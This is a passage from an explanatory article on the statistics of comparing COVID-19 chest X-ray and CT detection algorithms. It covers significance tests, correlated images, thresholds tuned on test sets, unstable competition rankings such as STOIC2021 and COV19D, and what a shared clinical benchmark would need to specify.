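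The same test can check published claims. In *Deep Learning COVID-19 Features on CXR using Limited Training Data Sets*, Oh, Park and Ye (2020) compared their network with COVID-Net on the same data and reported "significantly improved" sensitivity to COVID-19, 100% against 80%. Their published precisions fit 10 out of 10 cases detected against 8 out of 10, and Chen, Ji and colleagues' table also lists 10 positives in COVID-Net's test set. The difference would then be two X-rays. If the networks were equally sensitive, two X-rays on which they disagreed would both favor the same network half the time, so the result is no evidence that either is more sensitive.

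In *Identification of images of COVID-19 from Chest X-rays using Deep Learning*, Sarkar, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2020) tested image-analysis software on 100 COVID-19-positive images from COVIDx. Cognex, which makes the software, funded the study. The software detected 97 of the positives when it analysed only the lungs, and COVID-Net detected 91. The researchers wrote that the software "significantly outperforms all other models" on COVID-19 and normal images, although another network had a higher sensitivity for normal images (99% against 98%).

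Whether 97 against 91 is significant depends on which images each program missed, which they don't report:

| Images that only the Cognex software missed | Images that only COVID-Net missed | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 15% |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if COVID-Net also missed all three images that the Cognex software missed. When the software used the whole image, it detected 95 positives, and its lead over COVID-Net would not be significant however their misses overlapped. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that 100 images per class is too few and that a test set should have thousands.

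Researchers often compare two AUROCs with a test that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. Each positive case gets a value equal to the share of negatives that score below it. In the earlier example with seven patients, the three positives have values of 1, 1 and 0.75, and their average is the AUROC of 0.92. Each negative likewise gets the share of positives that score above it. The test calculates these values for both algorithms and takes the difference for each case. It then divides the variance of the positives' differences by the number of positives, does the same for the negatives, and adds the two results to get the variance of the gap between the AUROCs. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times the square root of that variance.

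### Many images, few patients

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Two X-rays of one patient, or neighbouring slices of one CT scan, look much alike, so an algorithm that misses COVID-19 in one will probably miss it in the other. The second image therefore adds less information than a new patient would.

If each patient contributes *k* images and the results for images of the same patient have a correlation of *r*, then *n* images are equivalent to about *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent cases. The test set in *Identification of images of COVID-19 from Chest Computed Tomography (CT) images* (2020) had 4,346 COVID-19 slices. If these were independent cases, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. If each patient had contributed 50 slices with a correlation of 0.5 (invented figures), the slices would be equivalent to about 170 independent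 cases, and the margin would be 4.5 points.

X-ray datasets have the same problem to a smaller degree. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used 2,362 images from 1,384 patients, and its network detected 156 of 179 positive test images, or 87%. Treating the images as independent gives a margin of about 5 points. If the positive test images also averaged 1.7 per patient, they came from about 105 people, and the margin could be as large as 6.4 points. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation between images of the same patient by bootstrapping, but they must draw whole patients rather than single images at random from the test set, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times.

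### Choosing the threshold on the test set

If developers try several thresholds on the test set and report the best result, instead of choosing one beforehand on separate data, they are partly fitting the threshold to chance features of that sample.

Choosing the threshold that works best on the test cases inflates accuracy, even for an algorithm that assigns scores at random. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, such an algorithm averages 50% accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance and 62% at the best threshold for those 20 cases. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the second figure falls to 54%. The bias shrinks as the test set grows, so it is largest for the small test sets that were common in 2020.

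*Deep-COVID* (Minaee, Kafieh and colleagues, 2020) tested four networks on 100 COVID-19 X-rays and 3,000 others. It compared their specificities at thresholds set to give 98% sensitivity on those same images. To detect exactly 98 of 100 positives, a threshold must fall between the second-lowest and third-lowest positive scores, so a couple of unusual X-rays determine it. The best specificity was 92.9%, with a margin of error of about 1 point because it was measured on 3,000 images. That margin leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold, and a different 100 positives could have moved the threshold enough to change the specificity by more than 1 point. Minaee and colleagues published intervals and called for a larger set of COVID-19 images to make the estimates more reliable.

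### The luck of the winner

The top score in a long list is usually too high. If 20 algorithms all have a true sensitivity of 90% and each is tested on its own 96 positives, the best score will be about 95% on average. A reader could easily mistake this for a real five-point lead. On a shared test set, the scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Comparing many algorithms also requires many tests, and some will be significant by chance. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so a simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 45. The number of shared positive cases needed to distinguish sensitivities of 90% and 95% then rises from about 280 to about 600.

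Reusing a public test set creates a similar problem, even if each paper reports only one comparison. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, call this an implicit multiple comparison problem. If 50 groups try their designs on the same images, one may do well by chance, and readers may never hear about the other attempts.

### How stable are competition rankings?

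Medical imaging competitions, called challenges, avoid many of the problems of comparing separate papers because every algorithm runs on the same cases. But their rankings can still be unstable. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 challenges held up to the end of 2016. These included 549 tasks, with a median of only 20 test cases.

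They then took results from the 2015 challenges in segmentation, where an algorithm outlines an organ or tumour, and used bootstrapping to redraw the test cases 1,000 times. The winner stayed the same in only 21% of the tasks when they ranked algorithms by how well the outlines overlapped, and in 11% and 9% when they ranked them by two measures of the distance between the outlines. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could have come first if the organisers had left out a particular test case, though not the same case for every team.

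These results predate the pandemic and concern segmentation. Detection probably needs more cases, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong, while an outline can be partly right and so provides more information per image. In André and colleagues' simulations, an interval 10 points wide required about 50 cases for segmentation and 250 for classification. Organisers can show the uncertainty in a ranking with the free software described in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021).

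Ordinary papers also have this problem. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference, more than 80% of which claimed to outperform earlier methods. The median classification paper had 500 test images and an accuracy gain of one percentage point. The estimated probability that the winning method was not really better than the runner-up was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. These estimates are approximate because the papers didn't report how often the two methods were right on the same cases, so the team used typical values from other data.

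They calculate that a one-point improvement needs at least 4,000 test images to be convincing. The paired formula above gives about 7,000 for 80% power if the two methods disagree on 9% of the cases. But a larger test set reduces only the effect of chance, and rankings can still change from one hospital to the next.

Some competitions do find real differences between algorithms. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, which scores each entry on two test sets, one during the contest and one at the end. They measured noise by the spread of the differences between the two scores, and compared it with the gap between the winner and the entry at the top-10% mark. In five contests, the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, scores fell between the first test set and the second by more than the gap. The other two contests, one on outlining nerves and one on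 COVID-19 abnormalities, had neither problem. The COVID-19 winner was therefore probably better than the entry at the top-10% mark, though the comparison doesn't show that it was better than the runner-up.

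## What has been found when algorithms were run on the same test data?

When several algorithms classify the same cases, differences in patients, labels and units of counting can no longer explain the gaps between their scores. Some researchers retrain published designs on one dataset and test them on the same cases, as Harkness and colleagues did with ten X-ray designs, none of which reached an AUROC of 0.90. This helps a developer choose a network, but it doesn't show how much better or worse each original algorithm was because of its own training data. Other researchers test finished algorithms unchanged, which compares the programs a hospital could install.

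### Published designs, retrained

An early comparison for CT came from He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models and Automated Model Design for COVID-19 Detection*. They started from a large public Chinese dataset, corrected its errors, and kept 3,993 scans from 2,698 patients with COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal lungs. They then trained a series of standard networks to tell the three groups apart. Networks that analysed the scan as a volume generally did better than those that analysed it slice by slice. Three of the volume networks scored as follows:

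| Network | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet3D121** | 88.63% | 88.14% | 0.940 |
| **ResNet3D34** | 87.83% | 86.04% | 0.959 |
| **MNas3DNet41** | 87.14% | 87.25% | 0.957 |

DenseNet3D121 ranks first by accuracy and F1 but last by AUROC, so even on identical scans, which model ranks first depends on the measure. The accuracies are also only 1.5 points apart, and each would have a margin of error of about 2 points if the team tested on a fifth of the scans, or about 800.

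The training method also affected performance. He and colleagues report that mixup, which trains a network on blends of two scans, can greatly improve performance. They also tuned the networks' settings extensively. A comparison of designs is therefore fair only if each is trained and tuned with similar care.

In *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans* (2025), Jaiswal, Fervers and colleagues retrained three designs that other groups had published in 2020: COVNet, DeCoVnet and AD3D-MIL. They used 991 scans from three Chinese centres for training, then tested the designs on 300 other scans from the same centres and 300 from university hospitals in Cologne, Frankfurt and Heidelberg. Half the test patients had COVID-19, with visible pneumonia and a positive RT-PCR result from the 48 hours before the scan. The other half had viral or bacterial pneumonia, in equal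 numbers.

| Design | First published result | Cross-validation | Test, China | Test, Germany | Test, all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVNet** | AUROC above 0.95 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| **DeCoVnet** | 90.1% | 82.0% | 76.4% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| **AD3D-MIL** | 97.9% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% | 73.9% |

(All figures are accuracies except COVNet's first published result. Its AUROC on the 600 test scans was 0.86.)

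On the shared test, AD3D-MIL's accuracy was 24 points below its first published figure, and DeCoVnet's was 15 points below. AD3D-MIL was almost eight points ahead of DeCoVnet in the original papers but one point behind it on the shared test. Cross-validation also gave the wrong order, with AD3D-MIL first and COVNet last. The test on all 600 scans reversed that order, putting COVNet first and AD3D-MIL last.

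None of the differences on the 600 scans was statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that COVNet is the best of the three designs. Designs with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. COVNet classified about 16 more scans correctly than AD3D-MIL, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.20. Based on these figures, the two must have classified roughly 150 scans differently, a quarter of the total.

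In an experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, three quite different designs did about equally well after training on the same scans. The team concludes that performance depends much more on the training data than on the design. The result supports the point about design, but the team never tested the effect of training data by varying the training scans while keeping the test fixed. The test patients also differed from those in the original papers and were harder to classify. DeCoVnet's developers had used healthy people as controls, and AD3D-MIL's had included people without pneumonia. The fall in accuracy from the original results could therefore come largely from the change in test patients.

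### Why the organiser should not have an entry

Jaiswal and colleagues also collected results from papers whose developers had run COVNet or DeCoVnet against a design of their own:

| Groups in the dataset | Measure | COVNet | DeCoVnet | The developers' own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19, other pneumonia, no pneumonia** | Accuracy | not tested | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| **COVID-19, H1N1 influenza, other pneumonia** | Accuracy | 68.2% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
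| **COVID-19, H1N1 influenza, other pneumonia, healthy** | Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| **COVID-19, other pneumonia, tuberculosis, healthy** | Sensitivity | 89.8% | 91.1% | 95.6% |
| **COVID-19, healthy** | Accuracy | 93.8% | 90.3% | 97.1% |

Each row compares algorithms on the same data, and the developers' own design came first every time. One likely reason is that developers tune their own network carefully but run rival networks with default settings. Another is that groups seldom publish a design that lost. The order of the two outside designs is less suspect because the developers had no stake in it, but it changes between rows. DeCoVnet beat COVNet by 25 points in the third row and lost to it by 3.5 in the last.

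A shared test set is therefore not enough if a designer of one of the algorithms runs the test. Jaiswal and colleagues designed none of the three algorithms they compared, which makes the near-tie they found more believable than the five wins in the table.

### STOIC2021: a hidden test set for CT

In a competition, the organisers keep the answers, and the developers, who know their own algorithms best, prepare the entries. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that also hid the test scans. Its data came from STOIC, a study sponsored by the public hospital group of Paris, with CT scans of 10,735 people. The organisers released 2,000 scans for training and kept the rest on a competition platform, where participants could not download them.

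The competition had several rounds:

1. Teams trained algorithms on the 2,000 public scans and submitted the programs. The platform ran them on 200 hidden patients and showed the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams had to wait a week between submissions, and 30 teams made 119 in total.
2. Twenty teams entered the qualifying test on 800 other patients. Each had a single attempt, so nobody could tune an algorithm to this set.
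3. Ten teams went through to the final, and eight of them submitted the code for training their algorithm. The organisers ran this code on 9,724 scans, most of which the teams had never seen, and tested the results on about 1,000 further patients. Six of the eight entries completed training.

Boulogne and colleagues ranked entries by how well they predicted which patients with a positive RT-PCR test would be intubated or die within a month, not by how well they detected COVID-19. They also calculated an AUROC for the presence of COVID-19 among all patients, but only as extra feedback.

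| Entry | AUROC for presence of COVID-19 | AUROC for severe disease (used for the ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| **Code 1055 (winner)** | 0.616 | 0.815 |
| **simon.j** | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| **Flying Bird** | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| **Organisers' baseline** | 0.818 | 0.775 |

The competition's winner was the worst of the finalists at detecting COVID-19. Boulogne and colleagues explain that the teams had no incentive to work on detection. The winner would have been a poor choice for a hospital that needed to sort infected from uninfected patients, even though the test was large, well run and hidden from the teams.

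The best single team achieved an AUROC of 0.845 for detection, and averaging the predictions of the three best entries raised it only to 0.849. The organisers' simple baseline scored 0.818. These figures are far below the 0.95 that COVNet's developers had reported, but close to the 0.80 that Ikenoue and colleagues measured for Ali-M3 in Japanese patients with symptoms. In both the competition and the Ali-M3 test, doctors had suspected COVID-19 in the uninfected patients too.

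The STOIC scores might have been higher if teams had competed on detection. The labels also contained errors, which may have lowered the scores. In the STOIC study, when doctors repeated a negative RT-PCR test in patients with typical signs, 39% of the repeats came back positive, so some of the patients counted as false positives in the competition were probably infected.

### COV19D: six years of competitions on CT

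The longest series of COVID-19 detection competitions is COV19D, which researchers in Athens and London have organised alongside a research conference every year from 2021 to 2026. The organisers hold the database that the scans come from and decide who may use it.

The test data are less well hidden than in STOIC2021. According to *COVID Detection in Chest CTs* (2021), written by entrants in the first edition, the organisers released the test scans but withheld the labels. The rules for the latest edition, on the website of PHAROS AI Factory (2026), are similar. Teams received the test scans on 9 March 2026 and had until 15 March to submit their predictions, code and a paper. Boulogne and colleagues point out that this format lets participants tamper with their predictions. A team could, for instance, have a radiologist read the scans. As a check, the 2026 organisers asked the top three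 teams for their trained models.

The score is macro F1. F1 combines precision and sensitivity. The organisers calculate it once with COVID-19 as the class to find and once with non-COVID-19, then average the two.

*Enhanced detection of the presence and severity of COVID-19 from CT scans* (2023) gives the winning test scores for the first two editions of the COV19D competition as 90.43% in 2021 and 89.11% in 2022, when two teams tied. One of the 2022 winners was FDVTS, a team from Fudan University. *FDVTS's Solution for 2nd COV19D Competition on COVID-19 Detection and Severity Analysis* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of 93.3% on the 484 validation scans, whose labels the teams could see. FDVTS therefore scored about four points lower on the test scans, whose labels the teams couldn't see.

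The CT models among the 70 in Chen, Ji and colleagues' table had an average accuracy of 90.13%. Single groups reported these results for their own models. The best entries in an open competition had macro F1 scores of about the same value, though the comparison is rough because macro F1 and accuracy are different measures.

### Scoring each hospital separately

By 2025 the organisers had changed the rules to reward algorithms that work in more than one place. The scans now came from four hospitals, and the final score was the average of four separate macro F1 scores (Kollias, Arsenos and Kollias, 2025, *PHAROS-AFE-AIMI*). Two teams, FDVTS and ACVLAB, tied for first place with 77.6%.

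The 2026 edition used the same scoring, and FDVTS won. Yang, Bui and colleagues (2026) came second. Their entry, described in *Halfway to 3D*, combined one network that analysed the whole scan with another that analysed slices cut in three directions.

| Entry | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisers' baseline, 2025 test** | 85.8% | 65.3% | 44.2% | 85.1% | 70.1% |
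| **ACVLAB, 2025 test** | 94.2% | 74.2% | 51.2% | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| **FDVTS, 2025 test** | 96.2% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 92.1% | 77.6% |
| **Yang and colleagues, 2026 test** | 91.4% | 71.2% | 49.5% | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| **Yang and colleagues, 2026 validation** | 96.6% | 94.3% | 50.0% | 91.9% | 83.2% |

(The table assumes that both editions list the hospitals in the same order, as the pattern of scores suggests.)

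Kollias and colleagues take the range from about 50% to 96% as a sign that algorithms need to keep learning as they meet new data. But the third hospital's scores probably reflect a lack of COVID-19 scans in its validation data rather than guessing by the algorithms. According to *A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (2026), that hospital supplied 39 COVID-19 scans for training and none for validation. Without any positive scans, an algorithm can't have a true positive, so its F1 for COVID-19 counts as zero. Even an algorithm that makes no mistakes therefore scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%. Yang and colleagues' 50.0% in validation was the highest possible score for that hospital, and the highest possible average across hospitals was 87.5%.

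The 2025 test set must have included at least one COVID-19 scan from the third hospital, because ACVLAB scored above 50% there, but it probably included very few. If Yang and colleagues' algorithm missed all the positives from this hospital in the 2026 test, its score of 49.5% would mean it classified about 98% of the hospital's scans correctly.

FDVTS and ACVLAB tied only because ACVLAB was 2.2 points ahead at the third hospital, a lead that may have come from one or two scans. Averaged over the other three hospitals, FDVTS scored 87.1% and ACVLAB 86.4%. Both figures are close to the winning scores of 2021 and 2022, so the new scoring explains most of the fall from about 90% to 77.6%.

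The same effect makes it hard to compare the teams' own papers with the leaderboard. Yang and colleagues give two macro F1 scores for their combined algorithm on the validation scans: 94.3%, which appears to pool all the scans, and 83.2%, which is the average over the four hospitals. The test score was 75.1%. Of the 19-point drop from 94.3% to 75.1%, 11 points probably come from the method of averaging and eight from the change of scans. *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports 94.68% on validation scans, in an edition whose winners scored 77.6%.

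About 70% of the eight-point fall from validation to test came from the second hospital, where Yang and colleagues' score fell from 94.3% to 71.2%. Both 2025 winners also scored below 75% there. The test scans from that hospital may be harder, or the mix of positive and negative scans may have changed. In the 2025 edition, 42% of validation scans and 23% of test scans were positive (calculated from the published totals). Lower prevalence reduces precision, which lowers the F1 score for COVID-19.

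Still, the competition's rankings do seem to reflect real differences between the entries. FDVTS shared first place in 2022 and 2025 and won in 2026, which would be unlikely if the ranking were mostly luck. Part of its advantage may come from experience with this database, which would help less at hospitals that did not contribute to it.

### Finished X-ray models on hospital data they had not seen

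The largest comparison of finished algorithms covers chest X-rays in general. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran ten published models or variants of them on 466,135 X-rays from 12 datasets in six countries. The models are designed to detect findings such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or pneumonia. None of the results measures COVID-19 detection, but COVID-19 studies use many of the same kinds of network and public dataset.

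Seven of the datasets were public collections. The other five came from institutions in China, Japan and Germany, and none of the models could have been trained on them. The team used the models' original weights but trained an extra classifier on top of one of them. For each finding in each dataset, they set the threshold so that a model detected 95% of the positives, then measured specificity. One of the ten models outputs only yes or no, with no adjustable threshold, so the team assessed it separately.

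The two best models, MAVL and MedKLIP, both had an average specificity of 0.37, so a hospital using either to rule out disease would correctly clear about a third of the X-rays without the finding. Only 18–19% of their positive calls were right.

Most models did worse on the institutions' X-rays than on the public ones. Specificity was 0.15 lower for DenseNet, 0.13 lower for MAVL and 0.09 lower for MedKLIP. MAVL was among the leaders on the public data, but MedKLIP was clearly the best on the institutions' data, at about 0.33. One reason for the drop may be familiarity, since DenseNet's developers had trained it on images from at least four of the seven public collections. But the institutions also had different patients and labelled different findings, so familiarity alone doesn't account for the drop.

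No model was best everywhere. In Spain, ResNet had the highest specificity (0.48) and MAVL came fourth (0.40). In Germany, DenseNet, one of the three best models overall, came fourth. Specificity also varied with the type of finding, averaging 0.34 for findings spread over a large area, such as fluid in the lungs, and 0.15 for small ones, such as nodules.

Even these results may be better than a hospital would get on the first day of use, because the team chose each threshold using the test X-rays.

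### Can a winner lose at the next hospital?

A serious objection to ranking algorithms at all is that their order can change from place to place. AD3D-MIL was the most accurate of three designs in China and the least accurate in Germany. ACVLAB and FDVTS each ranked first at two of four hospitals. If the order changes, a hospital can't rely on a ranking from elsewhere and has to test the algorithms on its own patients.

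The conclusion is right, but some algorithms do travel well. Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, trained a model on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. They took care to draw positives and controls from the same hospitals and the same months, which removes many possible shortcuts. They then ran the finished model, with one fixed threshold, on later patients from Detroit and on three outside datasets:

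| Test set | Share of X-rays positive | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detroit, October 2020** | 8% | 0.82 | 51% | 94% |
| **Valencia region, Spain** | 49% | 0.81 | 52% | 91% |
| **University of Wisconsin** | 11% | 0.82 | 50% | 95% |
| **MIDRC, a collection from several US institutions** | 12% | 0.79 | 45% | 92% |

The model's results barely changed between sites, but it detected only about half the infected patients. It would have detected a smaller share if Zhang and colleagues had not used another program to remove X-rays that looked normal.

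Their results also show how a hospital could misread a local test. Based on the figures in the table, the model's accuracy would be about 90% in Detroit and 72% in the Valencia region. A Valencia hospital that looked only at accuracy might reject the model for failing to transfer, even though nearly all the difference comes from prevalence.

Local testing also can't replace a shared test, because a single hospital has too few patients to test every candidate algorithm. Under the assumptions used earlier, distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 95% takes about 280 infected patients when comparing two algorithms, and about 600 when comparing every pair among ten. A hospital could test a shortlist of two or three, but not the 70 models in Chen, Ji and colleagues' table.

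A shared test can produce that shortlist if weak algorithms perform poorly everywhere, and some evidence suggests they do. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, one model, X-Raydar, had a specificity of only 0.05–0.07 for small, medium and widespread findings. The three best models overall were also the top three in four of the six countries. In Harkness and colleagues' five test sets, XCEPTION NET always ranked first or second, and RES. ATTN. never ranked above eighth. The order changes most among algorithms with similar scores, where choosing the wrong one makes the least difference.

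A shared test is useful for shortlisting algorithms only if its data resemble a hospital's own. A shortlist based on COVIDx would have included CoroNet, which tied for first place on that dataset but came last of the three designs on X-rays from Leeds.

A shared test also helps a hospital interpret its own results. Suppose a German hospital had tested only AD3D-MIL and found an accuracy of 68%, against 80% in China. It could not have known whether its patients were harder to diagnose or the algorithm was unsuited to its scans. But Jaiswal and colleagues also tested COVNet, and its accuracy was only two points lower in Germany than in China. Patients who were harder to diagnose would probably have lowered the accuracy of both algorithms, so most of AD3D-MIL's loss seems specific to that algorithm. More than half of the German scans were low-dose, while all the Chinese ones were full-dose,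 and AD3D-MIL may be less accurate on the noisier low-dose images.

Part of the loss in accuracy may be reversible. AD3D-MIL's AUROC fell from 0.88 in China to 0.81 in Germany, less than its accuracy did, which suggests that its threshold was also wrong for the German scans. A hospital can correct a threshold with its own data. To find out whether the threshold is the problem, it would run the algorithm on its own patients alongside a second algorithm whose results on the shared test it already knows.

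## What would a shared benchmark have to specify?

A shared benchmark gives a hospital a useful shortlist only if the benchmark's patients, labels and scoring rule suit the decision the hospital has to make. Organisers have to choose and publish all three before testing any algorithm. Otherwise, they may unintentionally favour one entry, for example by picking a measure on which it happens to do well.

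### What the existing guidelines cover

Researchers can draw on several guidelines for medical AI studies. Most are lists of what to report:

- STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended an older checklist called STARD. The AI-specific topics include where the data came from, how people labelled them, external testing and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.
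- TRIPOD+AI is for models that estimate the probability of a present or future condition. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items.
- CLAIM is specific to medical imaging. The current version, by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, has 44 items. Roberts and colleagues used an earlier version to screen COVID-19 papers.
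- BIAS, a 2020 checklist, is for organisers of imaging competitions. They have to describe their data, labels, measures and ranking method, including what happens when an entry gives no result for a case.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a published result is likely to be biased, and it includes 18 questions about how researchers evaluate a model. Metrics Reloaded, a 2024 framework, helps researchers choose measures. Researchers describe their problem, including how common each class is and how serious each kind of error is, then follow decision trees to suitable measures.

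None of these is a design for a benchmark. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A developer could use healthy children as controls and still complete a reporting checklist, as long as the paper gave their ages. PROBAST+AI is stricter because it asks whether the participants were representative and the sample size reasonable, but it leaves both judgements to the assessor. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, reviewed 16 imaging-specific guidance documents and found that none covered everything from development to monitoring after deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* adds that completing a checklist does not certify that a system is clinically useful.

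### The clinical question

A shared benchmark would have to specify which clinical question the algorithms should answer. An emergency department may need to decide which patients should wait for their swab results in isolation, while a ward doctor may want to know whether a pneumonia already visible on a scan is COVID-19 or influenza. These questions have to be tested on different patients, so a benchmark that doesn't specify one will mix results that nobody can compare, as happened with the two algorithms in Pham and colleagues' survey.

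In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to describe the target population, the model's place in the patient's care and its intended users. A benchmark must also specify what information an algorithm may use. Moons and colleagues ask whether every input would have been available when the model was meant to be used. An algorithm for assigning beds, for instance, could not rely on a blood result that arrives two hours after the patient has a bed.

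### Patients and controls

The benchmark should include every eligible patient with suspected COVID-19 who arrives within stated dates. This consecutive enrolment prevents organisers from collecting clear-cut cases and healthy controls separately, which would make the test too easy. Researchers following CLAIM must state whether their series is consecutive, random or a convenience sample, but they may use any of the three.

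Consecutive enrolment is practical. Ikenoue and colleagues did it at 11 Japanese hospitals during the first months of the pandemic. The study *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* collected the first 1,000 consecutive outpatient and primary-care X-rays from each of three sectors of Glasgow's health service.

Some selection remains, because a doctor decides who has an X-ray. If doctors X-ray only the sicker patients, the benchmark measures performance only on those patients. Organisers should therefore count the people who had a swab but no X-ray. The 2015 version of STARD includes a flow diagram suited to this, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* notes.

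Under this design, the controls are patients whom doctors suspected of having COVID-19 but who turned out not to be infected, so they have the conditions that doctors must rule out. Among Ikenoue and colleagues' 617 patients with symptoms, 11% had chronic heart failure, 11% had chronic obstructive lung disease and 17% had cancer. A test set of healthy volunteers contains none of these conditions. Roberts and colleagues cite 13 papers in which the controls differed markedly from the COVID-19 patients in characteristics such as age.

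The season also matters, because a benchmark from a winter with little influenza can't show how often an algorithm mistakes influenza for COVID-19. Organisers can set a minimum number of influenza cases and keep enrolling until they reach it. If they add cases from elsewhere, they should report those separately, because an algorithm could classify them by differences between the sources rather than by signs of disease.

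Some groups of patients will still be missing from the benchmark. More than 350 experts contributed to STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on health datasets. Under these recommendations, those who compile a dataset should summarise which groups it contains, which are missing and why, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025).

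### The reference standard and the unit of analysis

A benchmark needs one rule for who counts as infected, covering the type of test, the time allowed between swab and scan, and what happens after a negative result. Without a common window, the same X-ray can be labelled positive at one hospital and negative at another. Ikenoue and colleagues excluded patients whose scan and first swab were more than seven days apart. A window of a day or two is more suitable for an emergency department, where doctors need to know whether the patient is infected now.

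The rule for repeat tests affects the labels too. Thirteen of the 289 infected patients in the Japanese study needed more than two RT-PCR tests to be diagnosed. If the hospitals had stopped after two, those 13 would have been among the controls, and an algorithm that correctly flagged them would have scored lower on specificity.

Repeating the test only when a doctor remains suspicious would also let the X-rays influence the labels, because doctors are more likely to remain suspicious when the X-ray looks typical of COVID-19. Swabbing everyone on a fixed schedule avoids this. Moons and colleagues ask whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors, which here means whether they had seen the X-ray.

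The unit of analysis should be the patient, because hospitals make isolation decisions for each patient, not each image slice. Each algorithm should return one score per patient, so that the benchmark also tests the developers' rule for combining slices or patches. The benchmark should state which image to use if a patient has several. CLAIM recommends putting all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, which also prevents leakage between the two.

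### Hospitals, machines and training data

A shared benchmark needs data from several hospitals because an algorithm can do well at one and poorly at another. The hospitals should differ in country and equipment, and each should supply both positive cases and controls. Setting a minimum number of positive cases per hospital avoids the scoring problem that the COV19D competition had with its third hospital.

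Equipment can affect the score even when the disease is the same. In Ikenoue and colleagues' study, Ali-M3's AUROC was 0.825 on CT scans with slices under 3 mm thick and 0.789 on thicker ones. The patients also differed, so slice thickness may not be the cause, but the comparison was possible only because slice thickness had been recorded. Organisers of an X-ray benchmark should record the manufacturer, whether the machine was portable, and the direction of the beam.

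Consecutive enrolment also removes some shortcuts. If staff X-ray patients before the swab result arrives, the result can't affect which machine they use. How ill the patient looks still can, so the benchmark should report results for portable and fixed machines separately.

A shared benchmark must not use test images from public collections, since developers may have trained on them, knowingly or not. Checking for copies is unreliable once collections include images from one another. A simpler safeguard is to accept finished algorithms first and enrol patients afterwards, so that no algorithm can have trained on the test X-rays.

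### Thresholds and calibration

Developers should fix each algorithm's threshold before the algorithm is tested, so that no one can fit it to the test cases. Roberts and colleagues expected developers to choose the threshold using their tuning data. Ikenoue and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.5 that Ali-M3's developers had used, and reported other values as a secondary analysis. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised sensitivity from 81% to 89% but cut specificity from 68% to 43%.

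A benchmark should report sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold to show how an algorithm would perform on a hospital's first day of using it. It should also report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold and can help show whether a weak algorithm only needs a new one. Organisers could add a second table of results after adjusting each threshold locally, but they would need data from extra patients for the adjustment.

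None of these measures shows calibration, which is how accurate the scores are as probabilities. If an algorithm gives 200 patients each a risk of 80%, about 160 of them should have COVID-19. A common way to check calibration is to plot the predicted risks against the share of patients at each risk level who had the disease.

Calibration depends on prevalence. Suppose an algorithm is well calibrated on data in which half the patients are infected, and a hospital then uses it where 15% are. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correct odds change in proportion to the odds of infection:

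new odds = old odds × (0.15/0.85) / (0.50/0.50)

A stated risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.176 gives 0.71 to 1, or a true risk of 41%, so only about 83 of the 200 patients would be infected. The AUROC would not change, because the patients would still be in the same order.

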